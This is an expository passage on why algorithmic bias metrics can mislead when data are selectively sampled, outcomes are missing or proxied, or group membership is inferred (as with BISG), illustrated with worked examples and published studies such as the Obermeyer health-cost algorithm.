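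Adding patients' own reports to the model raised its sensitivity from 58% to 69% among people who struggled to pay, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose that only a quarter of the mild cases in B enter the records. Measured sensitivity for B would then tend towards 84%, when the true value is 75%. Pooling the service's data with data from other services that had the same fault would narrow the 95% Wilson interval for B around 84%.

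| Recorded ill people in B | Interval for sensitivity | Includes the true 75%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% to 92% | Yes |
| 500 | 81% to 87% | No |
| 5,000 | 83% to 85% | No |

The smallest test is the only one whose interval includes the truth, and that is because it is so imprecise.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents a case of this "Big Data Paradox". A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. By May 2021 the survey overestimated uptake by 17 points compared with official vaccination records. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points.

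### When a model's scores survive selection

Selective data also affect models trained on them. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model for the recorded people would still give correct risks in the target population if, among people with the same features and group, entry into the data does not depend on the outcome. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022), a neuroscience paper, restates a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, under standard assumptions, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

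A short formula shows why. The odds of illness are the number of ill people divided by the number of healthy people. Among people with the same features and group,

recorded odds = true odds × (share of ill people recorded / share of healthy people recorded)

Suppose 20 of 100 such people are ill. If the records include half of the 100 regardless of illness, 10 of the 50 recorded people are ill, and the risk is still 20%. If the records include every healthy person but only half of the ill, 10 of 90 are ill, and the model learns a risk of 11%.

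How much selective sampling distorts comparisons between groups depends on what affects entry into the records besides illness. If the records leave out half of the ill people in both groups, a true risk of 20% appears as 11% in each. The scores are too low, but a given score still corresponds to the same true risk in A and B. If the records include all of the ill people in A but only a quarter of those in B, the same true risk appears as 20% in A and 6% in B. People in B would then need a much higher true risk than people in A to qualify for a scan.

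For the best group-aware model, the results are as follows.

| What affects entry into the data | Are scores correct in the target population? | Does a score mean the same in each group? |
|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome alone | No | Yes |
| Outcome together with features or group | No | Not in general |

The missing mild cases in B belong in the last row, because entry depends on both illness and group.

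Pfohl and colleagues tested three of these situations by training models on 50,000 selected records and testing them on 20,000 unselected ones. In one simulation, the selected data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it. By the formula, a true risk of 20% would become 33% in both groups. In another, the data included 80% of people without the outcome, but only half of the people with it in one group and a quarter in the other. The same risk would then become 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. The models' scores were wrong in the ways the theory predicted.

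The first row of the table needs two qualifications. Selection on features can make the scores unreliable if it removes some kinds of people entirely, because the model must then extrapolate to them from other people. Even when the scores remain correct, average metrics such as sensitivity can change if selection changes the mix of features among the recorded people.

### Why the records cannot reveal the cause

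Suppose the health service's records show 200 ill people in B, all with severe disease, and the model finds 180 of them. B may have only those 200 ill people, or it may have 400, including 200 with mild disease who never saw a doctor. The measured sensitivity of 90% is correct in the first case and 15 points too high in the second. The records would be the same in both cases, so no statistical test on them can tell which is true.

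Jones and colleagues argue that this problem applies to any dataset, because someone could construct opposing accounts of its causes that fit the data equally well but require different metrics. They conclude that every bias metric depends on assumptions about how the data arose and on ethical assumptions about which differences are legitimate.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a related result about incomplete data in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any statistical model in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, there is another model that fits the observed data exactly as well, but in which that chance depends only on values that researchers observed. The two models can make different predictions about what is missing, so a good fit is no evidence that the missing people resemble the others.

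Hinnefeld and colleagues deliberately biased their sample of US citizens. They kept 80% of the white citizens who were likely to sign up for a public service, 20% of the other white citizens and all of the Black citizens. Most of their six metrics showed more bias in this sample than in the unbiased one, but they also showed bias in the unbiased sample because the groups' true rates differed. An analyst usually has only one dataset, and so cannot tell how much of a metric's value comes from sampling.

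Outside information can narrow the possibilities. Official records revealed the errors in the vaccine surveys, but such records are rarely available for comparison. If the health service knew how likely each kind of person was to be included in its data, it could often correct the metric with weights.

The service could use a reliable prevalence figure to estimate how many ill people are missing from its records, but not how much their absence distorts its metric. If 20% of B is ill but the records suggest 11%, about half of the ill people are missing. Sensitivity among the ill people in the records would still be about 75% if the others were missing at random, but 90% if the missing people were the mild cases. To find out how far it can trust its metric, the service would have to find some of the missing people and check whether the model flags them.

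## Outcomes that are missing or wrongly recorded

A bias test can include everyone in the target population and still measure bias incorrectly because it lacks their true outcomes. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants commit crimes before trial only if a judge releases them. Hospitals often confirm a disease only in patients a doctor has sent for testing. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation.

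A doctor could still find out whether an untested patient has the disease. A refused loan applicant had no loan to repay, so the missing outcome is whether they would have repaid if the bank had lent to them.

### What happens when only flagged people are tested

The worked example has so far assumed that the health service knows who is ill. Suppose instead that it learns this only by scanning the people the model flags. The scans confirm 720 cases in A and 300 in B. The model missed another 80 ill people in A and 100 in B, who get no scan, so their illness is not recorded. Measured sensitivity is then 100% in both groups (720 out of 720 in A and 300 out of 300 in B). Medical researchers call this verification bias.

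The service could either leave unscanned people out of the test or count them as healthy.

| Rate | True values | Unscanned people left out | Unscanned people counted as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A 10%, B 20% | A 50%, B 65% | A 9%, B 15% |
| Sensitivity | A 90%, B 75% | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| False positive rate | A 10%, B 10% | A 100%, B 100% | A 9.9%, B 9.4% |
| Positive predictive value | A 50%, B 65% | A 50%, B 65% | A 50%, B 65% |

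The service can still measure positive predictive value, because it concerns only flagged people, all of whom had a scan. It can also measure the selection rate, which needs no outcomes. It can check calibration only for scores above the threshold. Counting unscanned people as healthy barely changes the false positive rate, because few of them are ill, but it misses a quarter of the disease cases in B and a tenth of those in A.

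The predictive value is reliable only while the model's own flags decide who gets a scan. If the service lowered the threshold, it would have no existing scan results for the newly flagged people. A bank has the same problem when it tests a new model on old loans, because the new model would approve some applicants whom the bank refused. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) tested common metrics against several kinds of faulty data and found that predictive parity was the most fragile and demographic parity the most robust.

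In practice, some missed patients return with symptoms and get a diagnosis later. Suppose this happens to half of the missed cases in A but only a quarter of those in B, where people find it harder to see a doctor. Measured sensitivity is then 94.7% in A and 92.3% in B, so the 15-point gap appears to be only 2.4 points.

The same problem affects courts and banks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most. Detaining a defendant who would not have reoffended is a mistake, but the court cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a lending model on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for applicants in general.

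The problem can also reinforce itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who repeatedly publish a model, observe outcomes only for people who score above its threshold, and use those outcomes to choose the next model. If they use no other outcomes, they train each new model on people the previous one accepted.

### A fair-looking lending policy

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a bank that compares sensitivity between groups only among approved applicants will always find a gap of zero. Sensitivity here is the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan, which is 100% in every group because everyone in the data got one.

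Two other metrics can also show no gap between groups among approved applicants when there is a gap among all applicants. One compares the share of each group that would repay, and the other compares the share of decisions about each group that were correct. For example, a bank could approve people with similar repayment rates from each group, even if repayment rates differ widely between the groups as a whole.

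Valdrighi and colleagues therefore fill in, or impute, the missing outcomes:

1. Train a second model on the outcomes of people whom the bank has approved.
2. Use it to estimate each refused applicant's chance of repaying.
3. Draw a "yes" or "no" for each refused applicant with that probability.
4. Calculate the metric from the real outcomes of approved applicants and the imputed outcomes of refused ones.

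Errors in the second model carry over into the metric. For sensitivity, the relation within each group is

measured sensitivity = true sensitivity × (1 − r × e / q)

Here r is the share of the group that the bank refused, e is the average predicted rate minus the true rate among those people, and q is the share of the whole group that counts as positive after imputation.

In the scan example, the model leaves 1,540 of the 2,000 people in B unflagged, so r is 77%. Of these 1,540 people, 100 (6.5%) are ill. If the second model predicts only 50 cases among them, e is about −3.2 percentage points and q is 17.5%. Measured sensitivity is then 86% instead of 75%, because the small error in predicted risk applies to so many people.

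| Imputed missed cases in A (true number 80) | Imputed missed cases in B (true number 100) | Measured sensitivity in A | Measured sensitivity in B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 40 | 50 | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 80 | 33 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| 80 | 200 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Even when the second model misses the same proportion of cases in both groups, as in the second row, the gap shrinks.

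For the two simpler metrics, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap is at most 5 points if the measured gap and the distortion from imputation are each at most 2.5 points. The bank cannot observe the distortion, because it depends on the unknown outcomes, but can estimate it by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This method works only if every kind of applicant the bank might refuse has had some chance of approval.

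The SELLF algorithm learns a lending policy by trial and error. It incurs a penalty when the measured gap is too large and another when approved and refused applicants become too different. The second penalty leads it to approve more doubtful applicants, whose outcomes then improve the imputation.

They tested SELLF in a simulation based on US credit scores, in which repaying a loan raised a person's score and defaulting lowered it. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money. The table shows averages over time.

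| Lending policy | True gap in sensitivity | Lender's money |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Older fairness method, using approved applicants' outcomes | 37 points | 1,627 |
| Same method, given every true outcome | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

The older method barely improved fairness because the gap it was meant to reduce always appeared to be zero. SELLF nearly closed the true gap, but its gain over the starting 1,000 units was about 60% smaller than the profit-only lender's.

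SELLF helped less in the other two simulations. For bail decisions, it reduced the gap in accuracy from 9 points to 5. For school admissions, it reduced the gap in the share of qualified students from 15 points to 12, still well above the 5-point target. All three simulations combined real data with invented rules about how people's circumstances change, so they provide little evidence of the cost to a real bank.

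### Older ways to recover missing outcomes

Lenders have long filled in outcomes for refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that extrapolate from approved applicants or reweight them. Reject inference takes little effort, but it can fail if the original decision-maker knew something missing from the data. If a loan officer refused people who seemed evasive in an interview, the refused applicants may be worse risks than approved ones with identical records.

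Another approach compares strict and lenient decision-makers. Some courts assign cases almost at random, so judges see similar defendants, but some judges release a larger share than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and have a model choose the 20 riskiest to detain. The analyst then compares the reoffending rate of the remaining 70 with that of the 70 the strict judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this method "contraction" and cites a bail study that used it to show that algorithms could outperform some judges.

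Contraction uses only real outcomes, but it needs near-random assignment of defendants to judges and can test only policies stricter than the lenient judge's. It gives no information about the ten defendants whom even that judge detained. A bias test would also need each judge to have seen enough defendants from each group.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using agreement between experts to fill in missing outcomes. If the experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes that such cases would have turned out badly and records that outcome. This helps with people whom nobody ever accepts, for whom reweighting cannot work because there are no similar accepted people to reweight. But the method also reproduces any mistake the experts share. For example, if every doctor overlooks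 the disease in people from B with mild symptoms, the method labels those people healthy.

The most direct remedy is to scan a random sample of the people the model did not flag. The service could scan a tenth of them, 656 people in A and 154 in B, and would expect to find about eight ill people in A and ten in B. Multiplying by ten gives the true 80 and 100 missed cases, which the service can use to calculate the true sensitivities.

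This would require 810 extra scans to find 18 cases, or 45 scans per case, compared with fewer than two per case among flagged people. The estimate would also be rough, because the service could easily find six or 14 cases in B instead of ten, which would put estimated sensitivity there at 83% or 68%. The service could improve the estimate by scanning more people in B.

Random acceptance is often hardest to justify where decisions are most serious. An unnecessary scan usually does limited harm, but a bank that lends at random to people it would otherwise refuse will lose money on some of them, and those borrowers may end up in debt. A court that releases high-risk defendants at random may expose other people to violence.

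### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

Complete records can still contain the wrong outcomes. Fawkes and colleagues point out that if a company trains a hiring model to predict performance reviews, a bias metric will inherit any bias in the reviews. Rearrest, the outcome in the COMPAS dispute, is a similar proxy.

An outcome can also be recorded accurately but be partly caused by the organisation itself. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that sets interest rates with a separate, older model. If that model sets higher rates for one group, people in that group will find their loans harder to repay. Their higher default rate is real, but a lending model trained on it will treat the effect of the bank's pricing as evidence about the borrowers.

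These faults are common in the data researchers use to develop fairness methods. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 standard datasets and found proxy outcomes in 69% of them and selection bias, which includes selective labels, in 85%. They also looked for policies like the bank's interest rates, and every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a misleading proxy. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

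The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and health.

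The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost, the outcome it predicted, because its scores were well calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the score that gave automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

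The difference arose because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Their costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists were lower, but their costs for emergency visits and dialysis were higher. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Because of this gap in spending, accurate predictions of cost necessarily underestimated how ill Black patients were.

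To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a programme without this bias. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the entry score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Separately from that result, Obermeyer and colleagues tried retraining the algorithm on a better outcome. They trained three models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

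| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients and made the model moderately worse at finding expensive patients. The increase was smaller than in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a model has to predict.

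Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

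Obermeyer discussed the subject again in June 2026 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, an American health policy organisation. According to its description, the episode covers AI bias in patient management and how much progress the health care industry has made since the study.

### Why the faulty outcome cannot reveal the fault

Suppose the health service has no scans and treats doctors' diagnoses as the truth. Doctors have diagnosed 720 of the 800 ill people in A and 300 of the 400 in B, and have recorded everyone else as healthy. One model reproduces these diagnoses exactly. Another flags everyone who is really ill and no one else. The table shows how each performs when the service tests it against the diagnoses.

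| Rate measured against diagnoses | Model that copies doctors | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| False positive rate | A 0%, B 0% | A 1%, B 6% |
| Positive predictive value | A 100%, B 100% | A 90%, B 75% |

The model that copies doctors passes every test, although it misses a quarter of the ill people in B. The perfect model appears to make more mistakes in B than in A, because the ill people whom doctors overlooked count as false positives. An auditor who relied on these figures could reject the better model as biased.

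No other metric computed from the model's output, the recorded outcome and the group would help. Selection rates, error rates, predictive values and calibration all use some combination of these three columns, so if the columns stay the same, the metrics do too, whatever the truth about who is ill. Similarly, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that if police unfairly decide that minorities have violated parole, neither calibration nor equalized odds prevents a model from preserving that bias.

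An analyst needs outside information, such as a second measurement of the outcome, to detect the fault. Without it, the analyst can only use sensitivity analysis to work out how large the fault would have to be to change the conclusion. Obermeyer and colleagues could show the problem with costs because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. The health service could scan a random sample of patients, regardless of what their doctors had recorded.

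The second measurement may have some of the same faults as the first. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and Zink and colleagues found that medical records omit more conditions for people who struggle to get care. If that was true of Black patients at the hospital, the comparison at equal scores understated how much sicker they were. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but are available only for patients who were tested.

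## Unknown group membership and faulty population figures

Testing for bias also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and organisations often lack this information. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race or ethnicity, except for mortgages. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, add that health insurers lack this information for most members, because collecting it is expensive and some people fear discrimination if they answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) mentions privacy limits on what government agencies can share with each other.

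Without group labels, the health service would know that its model finds 85% of ill people, but not whether it finds a smaller share in some groups than in others. It could ask patients about their ethnicity or any disability. But if people who distrust doctors are less likely to answer, the test will leave out some of the people who most need to be included. Many organisations guess people's group membership instead of asking.

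### Inferring ethnicity from a surname and an address

The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each ethnic group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum of the same product over all groups

Here r is the group, s the surname and g the area. P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used BISG to check lenders for discrimination. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the example of someone called Smith who lives in California. (In practice, the areas are much smaller than a state.)

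| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Native American | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |

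About 12% of Americans but only 6% of Black Americans live in California, so a person named Smith is less likely to be Black if they live there.

The formula assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other break this assumption, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

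The CFPB tested BISG on about 190,000 mortgage applications that included the applicant's race and ethnicity. BISG distinguished Black applicants from everyone else with an AUC of 0.95, and it did about as well for white, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. For Native American and multiracial applicants, the AUC was only 0.68, and guessing would give 0.5.

The test also left out 12% of the original sample, nearly always because the surname was missing from the Census Bureau's list, which includes only names that at least 100 people share. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the list omits many minority surnames, so BISG can introduce its own selection bias. BISG is also no help in estimating disability, because surnames and addresses reveal little about it.

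Analysts can assign people to a group when their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the CFPB would have counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, 25% fewer than the true 11,073, and 13% of those counted were not Hispanic. Analysts can instead use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 60% probability of being Hispanic counts as 0.6 of a Hispanic applicant. The CFPB preferred weighting, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that uses it to measure the fairness of AI.

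### Random mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a proxy labels 10% of group A as B and 20% of group B as A, and its mistakes are unrelated to illness or the model's errors.

| Ill people | Really in A | Really in B | Found by the model | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 720 (648 found) | 80 (60 found) | 708 of 800 | 88.5% |
| Labelled B | 80 (72 found) | 320 (240 found) | 312 of 400 | 78% |

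The measured gap is 10.5 points instead of 15. Each label now covers a mixture of the two groups, which pulls their rates together:

measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" really in A + share of "B" really in B − 1)

Among ill people, this is 15 × (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 10.5.

The same proxy can shrink other metrics by different amounts. Among all 10,000 patients, only 1,600 of the 2,400 people labelled B belong to B, so the 5-point gap in selection rates shrinks to 3.1 points. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that hard labels give the rate among people who have the label, however many records the analyst collects. Xin and colleagues prove that the same mixing of groups occurs in regression, which auditors use to compare groups after adjusting for other characteristics.

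### Mistakes that are related to the outcome

Random errors in a proxy for group membership make the measured gap smaller than the true one. But the errors are often related to the outcome, and then the measured gap can be either too large or too small.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has 30 and 70. A proxy based on address classifies everyone in the richer neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poorer one as disadvantaged. The table shows the gap in loan approval rates under three policies. The first two come from the paper, and the third reverses the second.

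| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with hard labels | Gap with probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of the advantaged and 80% of the disadvantaged in the richer neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poorer one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves 80% of the advantaged and 70% of the disadvantaged in the richer neighbourhood, 30% and 20% in the poorer one | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

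Hard labels exaggerate the gap in all three cases, because living in the richer neighbourhood makes people more likely both to get a loan and to get the "advantaged" label. Probability weights are accurate only if neighbours from different groups have the same approval rate. In the third case, the bank favours the advantaged group within each neighbourhood, so the weights understate the gap.

An AI system meets this condition if the proxy uses all of the system's inputs, because people with the same inputs then get the same decision. But this only guarantees accurate selection rates. Sensitivity also depends on who is ill, and people with the same inputs may have different risks of illness in different groups.

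The scans could have a similar problem. Suppose the proxy relies on address, so the people it mislabels in B live near the hospital and those it mislabels in A live far away. If the model finds 90% of the ill people among those mislabeled in B and 60% among those mislabeled in A, measured sensitivity is 93% in A and 69% in B. The gap is 24 points, although the proxy mislabels the same number of people as when the gap was 10.5 points.

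Studies of real loans have found errors in both directions. Chen and colleagues used address alone to infer race in about 17 million mortgage applications where the applicant's race was known. Hard labels overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while probability weights understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants without a label. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that BISG's mistakes about Black Americans reduced measured approval gaps in small-business lending by 43%.

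Kallus and colleagues show that neither labels nor weights can generally establish the exact gap between groups. Suppose 100 people share a surname and an area, 50 of them belong to group B, and the bank approved 60 of the 100. Anywhere from 10 to 50 of the approved people could belong to B, so B's approval rate could be anything from 20% to 100%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. Unless the proxy perfectly predicts either group membership or outcomes, or the analyst makes strong assumptions, the data are consistent with many different gaps, though bounds can still be calculated.

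### Married women's surnames

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) documents an error related to the outcome. In voter records from six US states that ask voters their race, a version of BISG that also uses first names correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. It correctly identified 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women.

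About half of the difference among Asian voters came from women who shared the surname of a partner of another race. In North Carolina records, among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared it, the method correctly identified 10.9% from their current surname and 50.6% from their earlier one.

These women also differ politically from other women of the same race, which distorts estimates of how each group votes. Dasanaike gives a formula for the error when an analyst uses probability weights:

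error = m(1 − m)(a − b) / [mb + (1 − m)a] × d

Here m is the share of the group's women who have such a surname, and b is the average probability that the proxy gives them of belonging to the group. The group's other women get an average probability of a, and their average outcome is higher by d. If m is 13%, a is 65%, b is 15% and d is 10 points, the error is about 1 point, which is small for a group average but could matter when comparing men and women.

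The problem also affects a method designed to correct BISG's errors. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. But surnames taken at marriage violate the assumption, and Dasanaike found that the method nearly doubled the gap in party support between Asian men and women.

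### Broad categories

Even accurate group labels can hide a gap if they are too broad. Suppose group B consists of two communities, and the model finds 270 of the 300 ill people in the first and 30 of the 100 in the second. Its sensitivity for B is 75% overall, but it is 90% for the first community, the same as for group A, and 30% for the second, which is 60 points lower.

The average also depends on each community's share of the ill people. At a clinic where the two communities had equal numbers of ill people, sensitivity for B would be 60%, and the model would seem to have got worse even though its sensitivity for each community was unchanged.

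BISG has only six categories, one of which combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports criticism that these categories hide groups with distinct disparities. In medicine, *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024) cites a study by Movva and colleagues that found coarse race data concealed differences in how well clinical risk scores work. Finer categories would reveal more of these differences but leave fewer true cases in each group.

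### Measuring how representative a dataset is

To judge whether a dataset has the right share of each group, an analyst needs a benchmark. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, define representativeness by the distance between a dataset's average characteristics and a target. The smaller the distance, the more representative the dataset. If the target is 30% men and 70% young people, and the dataset has 25% men and 60% young people, one simple measure of the distance is

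|0.30 − 0.25| + |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.15

A dataset can have serious faults even when its distance from the target is zero. If the target is half women and half people over 65, a dataset with equal numbers of older women and younger men matches both proportions exactly but contains no older men. Borza and colleagues acknowledge that matching averages does not guarantee matching distributions.

They apply the definition to projects that recruit people from many sites, such as hospitals, without knowing exactly who will take part. Their method starts with a rough estimate of the mix of people at each site, recruits where that estimate suggests the sample will get closest to the target, then updates the estimates and repeats. In simulations with 20 sites and 50 rounds of 40 people, the best version split each round between sites and often did almost as well as a method that was given each site's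 true mix. The target was an equal share of each group, not the make-up of a real population.

More representative training data rarely made models fairer. When Borza and colleagues sampled directly from all the intensive-care records, no mix of groups gave equal AUC across ethnic groups or genders, although one did across age groups. When they had to recruit through hospitals, raising one ethnic or gender group's share above its share of the test data made the model worse for everyone. The mix of patients differs between hospitals, so recruiting more people from one group can change the data in other ways.

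Borza and colleagues suggest that some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. In a simplified model with a single feature, they show that equal expected errors require

records from B / records from A = (noise in B / noise in A)²

If outcomes in B were twice as noisy as in A, B would need four times as many records as A, whatever B's share of the population. In the Adult census records, changing the groups' shares had little effect on the gap in sensitivity between men and women, but using a more complex model reduced it.

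### Errors in the census

The benchmark may be wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) checked its 2020 census in two ways, including a follow-up survey. The table shows the survey's results, from the Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*, alongside 2010 figures from The Columbian's *Tiny fraction of U.S. missed in census higher for minorities*.

| Group | Error in 2010 | Error in 2020 |
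|---|---|---|
| Native Americans living on reservations | Almost 4.9% too low | 5.64% too low |
| Hispanic people | 1.5% too low | 4.99% too low |
| Black people | More than 2% too low | 3.30% too low |
| White people who are not Hispanic | 0.8% too high | 1.64% too high |
| Asian people | 0.08% too low | 2.62% too high |

These are net errors, meaning the people the census missed minus those it counted twice or by mistake. They largely cancelled out across groups, so the total count was only 0.24% too low, a difference that was not statistically significant. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the differences in net error between groups grew from 2010 to 2020. The census also undercounted children under five by 2.79%.

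Official data can also miss people in the place they come from. Dasanaike writes that Lebanon registers married women to vote in their husband's locality, so a woman who marries someone from elsewhere is missing from the register where she grew up.

### What a wrong benchmark damages

Suppose official figures miss 5% of group B, about the same as the error for Hispanic people in 2020. The health service then believes that B has 1,900 members instead of 2,000. If it weights its results by these figures, it gets an overall sensitivity of 85.2% instead of 85%. Even if the figures missed half of B, the result would be 87%. The 15-point gap would not change, because the service calculates sensitivity separately for each group.

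The gap can change if the service also uses official figures to weight people within a group. In the earlier example, the model finds 90% of the ill people in B who live near the hospital and 60% of the equal number who live far away. If official figures put the share who live far away at 30% instead of 50%, the weighted sensitivity is

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

and the gap seems to be 9 points instead of 15.

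Inferred group labels are another exception. BISG takes its probabilities from census data, so an undercount can change whom an analyst counts as a member of B, which can change the rate calculated for B.

### Choosing the right population

Accurate national population figures may still be the wrong benchmark for a lender, because the people who apply for loans differ from the population as a whole. In 2010, Hispanic people made up 14% of US adults but 7% of mortgage applicants, and Black people made up 12% of adults but 6% of applicants. A lender that added Hispanic applicants' records until they reached 14% of its data would make the data less representative of its applicants. The CFPB thinks this mismatch may explain why BISG, which relies on figures for the whole population, overestimated the number of minority applicants in the agency's test, including a 20% overestimate for Black applicants.

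A clinic's patients may likewise be older and sicker than the national population. Test data that matched that population would include many people the clinic never treats and too few of the patients it sees every day.

But a service's current users are not always the right benchmark either. Suppose B makes up 20% of a clinic's local population but only 8% of its patients, because people in B find it harder to get an appointment. Test data with 8% from B would match the current patients, but only a comparison with local residents would reveal that B is underrepresented among them. If the clinic decided to offer screening to every resident, the residents would become the target population, and the test data would have to include people from B who had never visited the clinic.

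## Correcting a metric or bounding its true value

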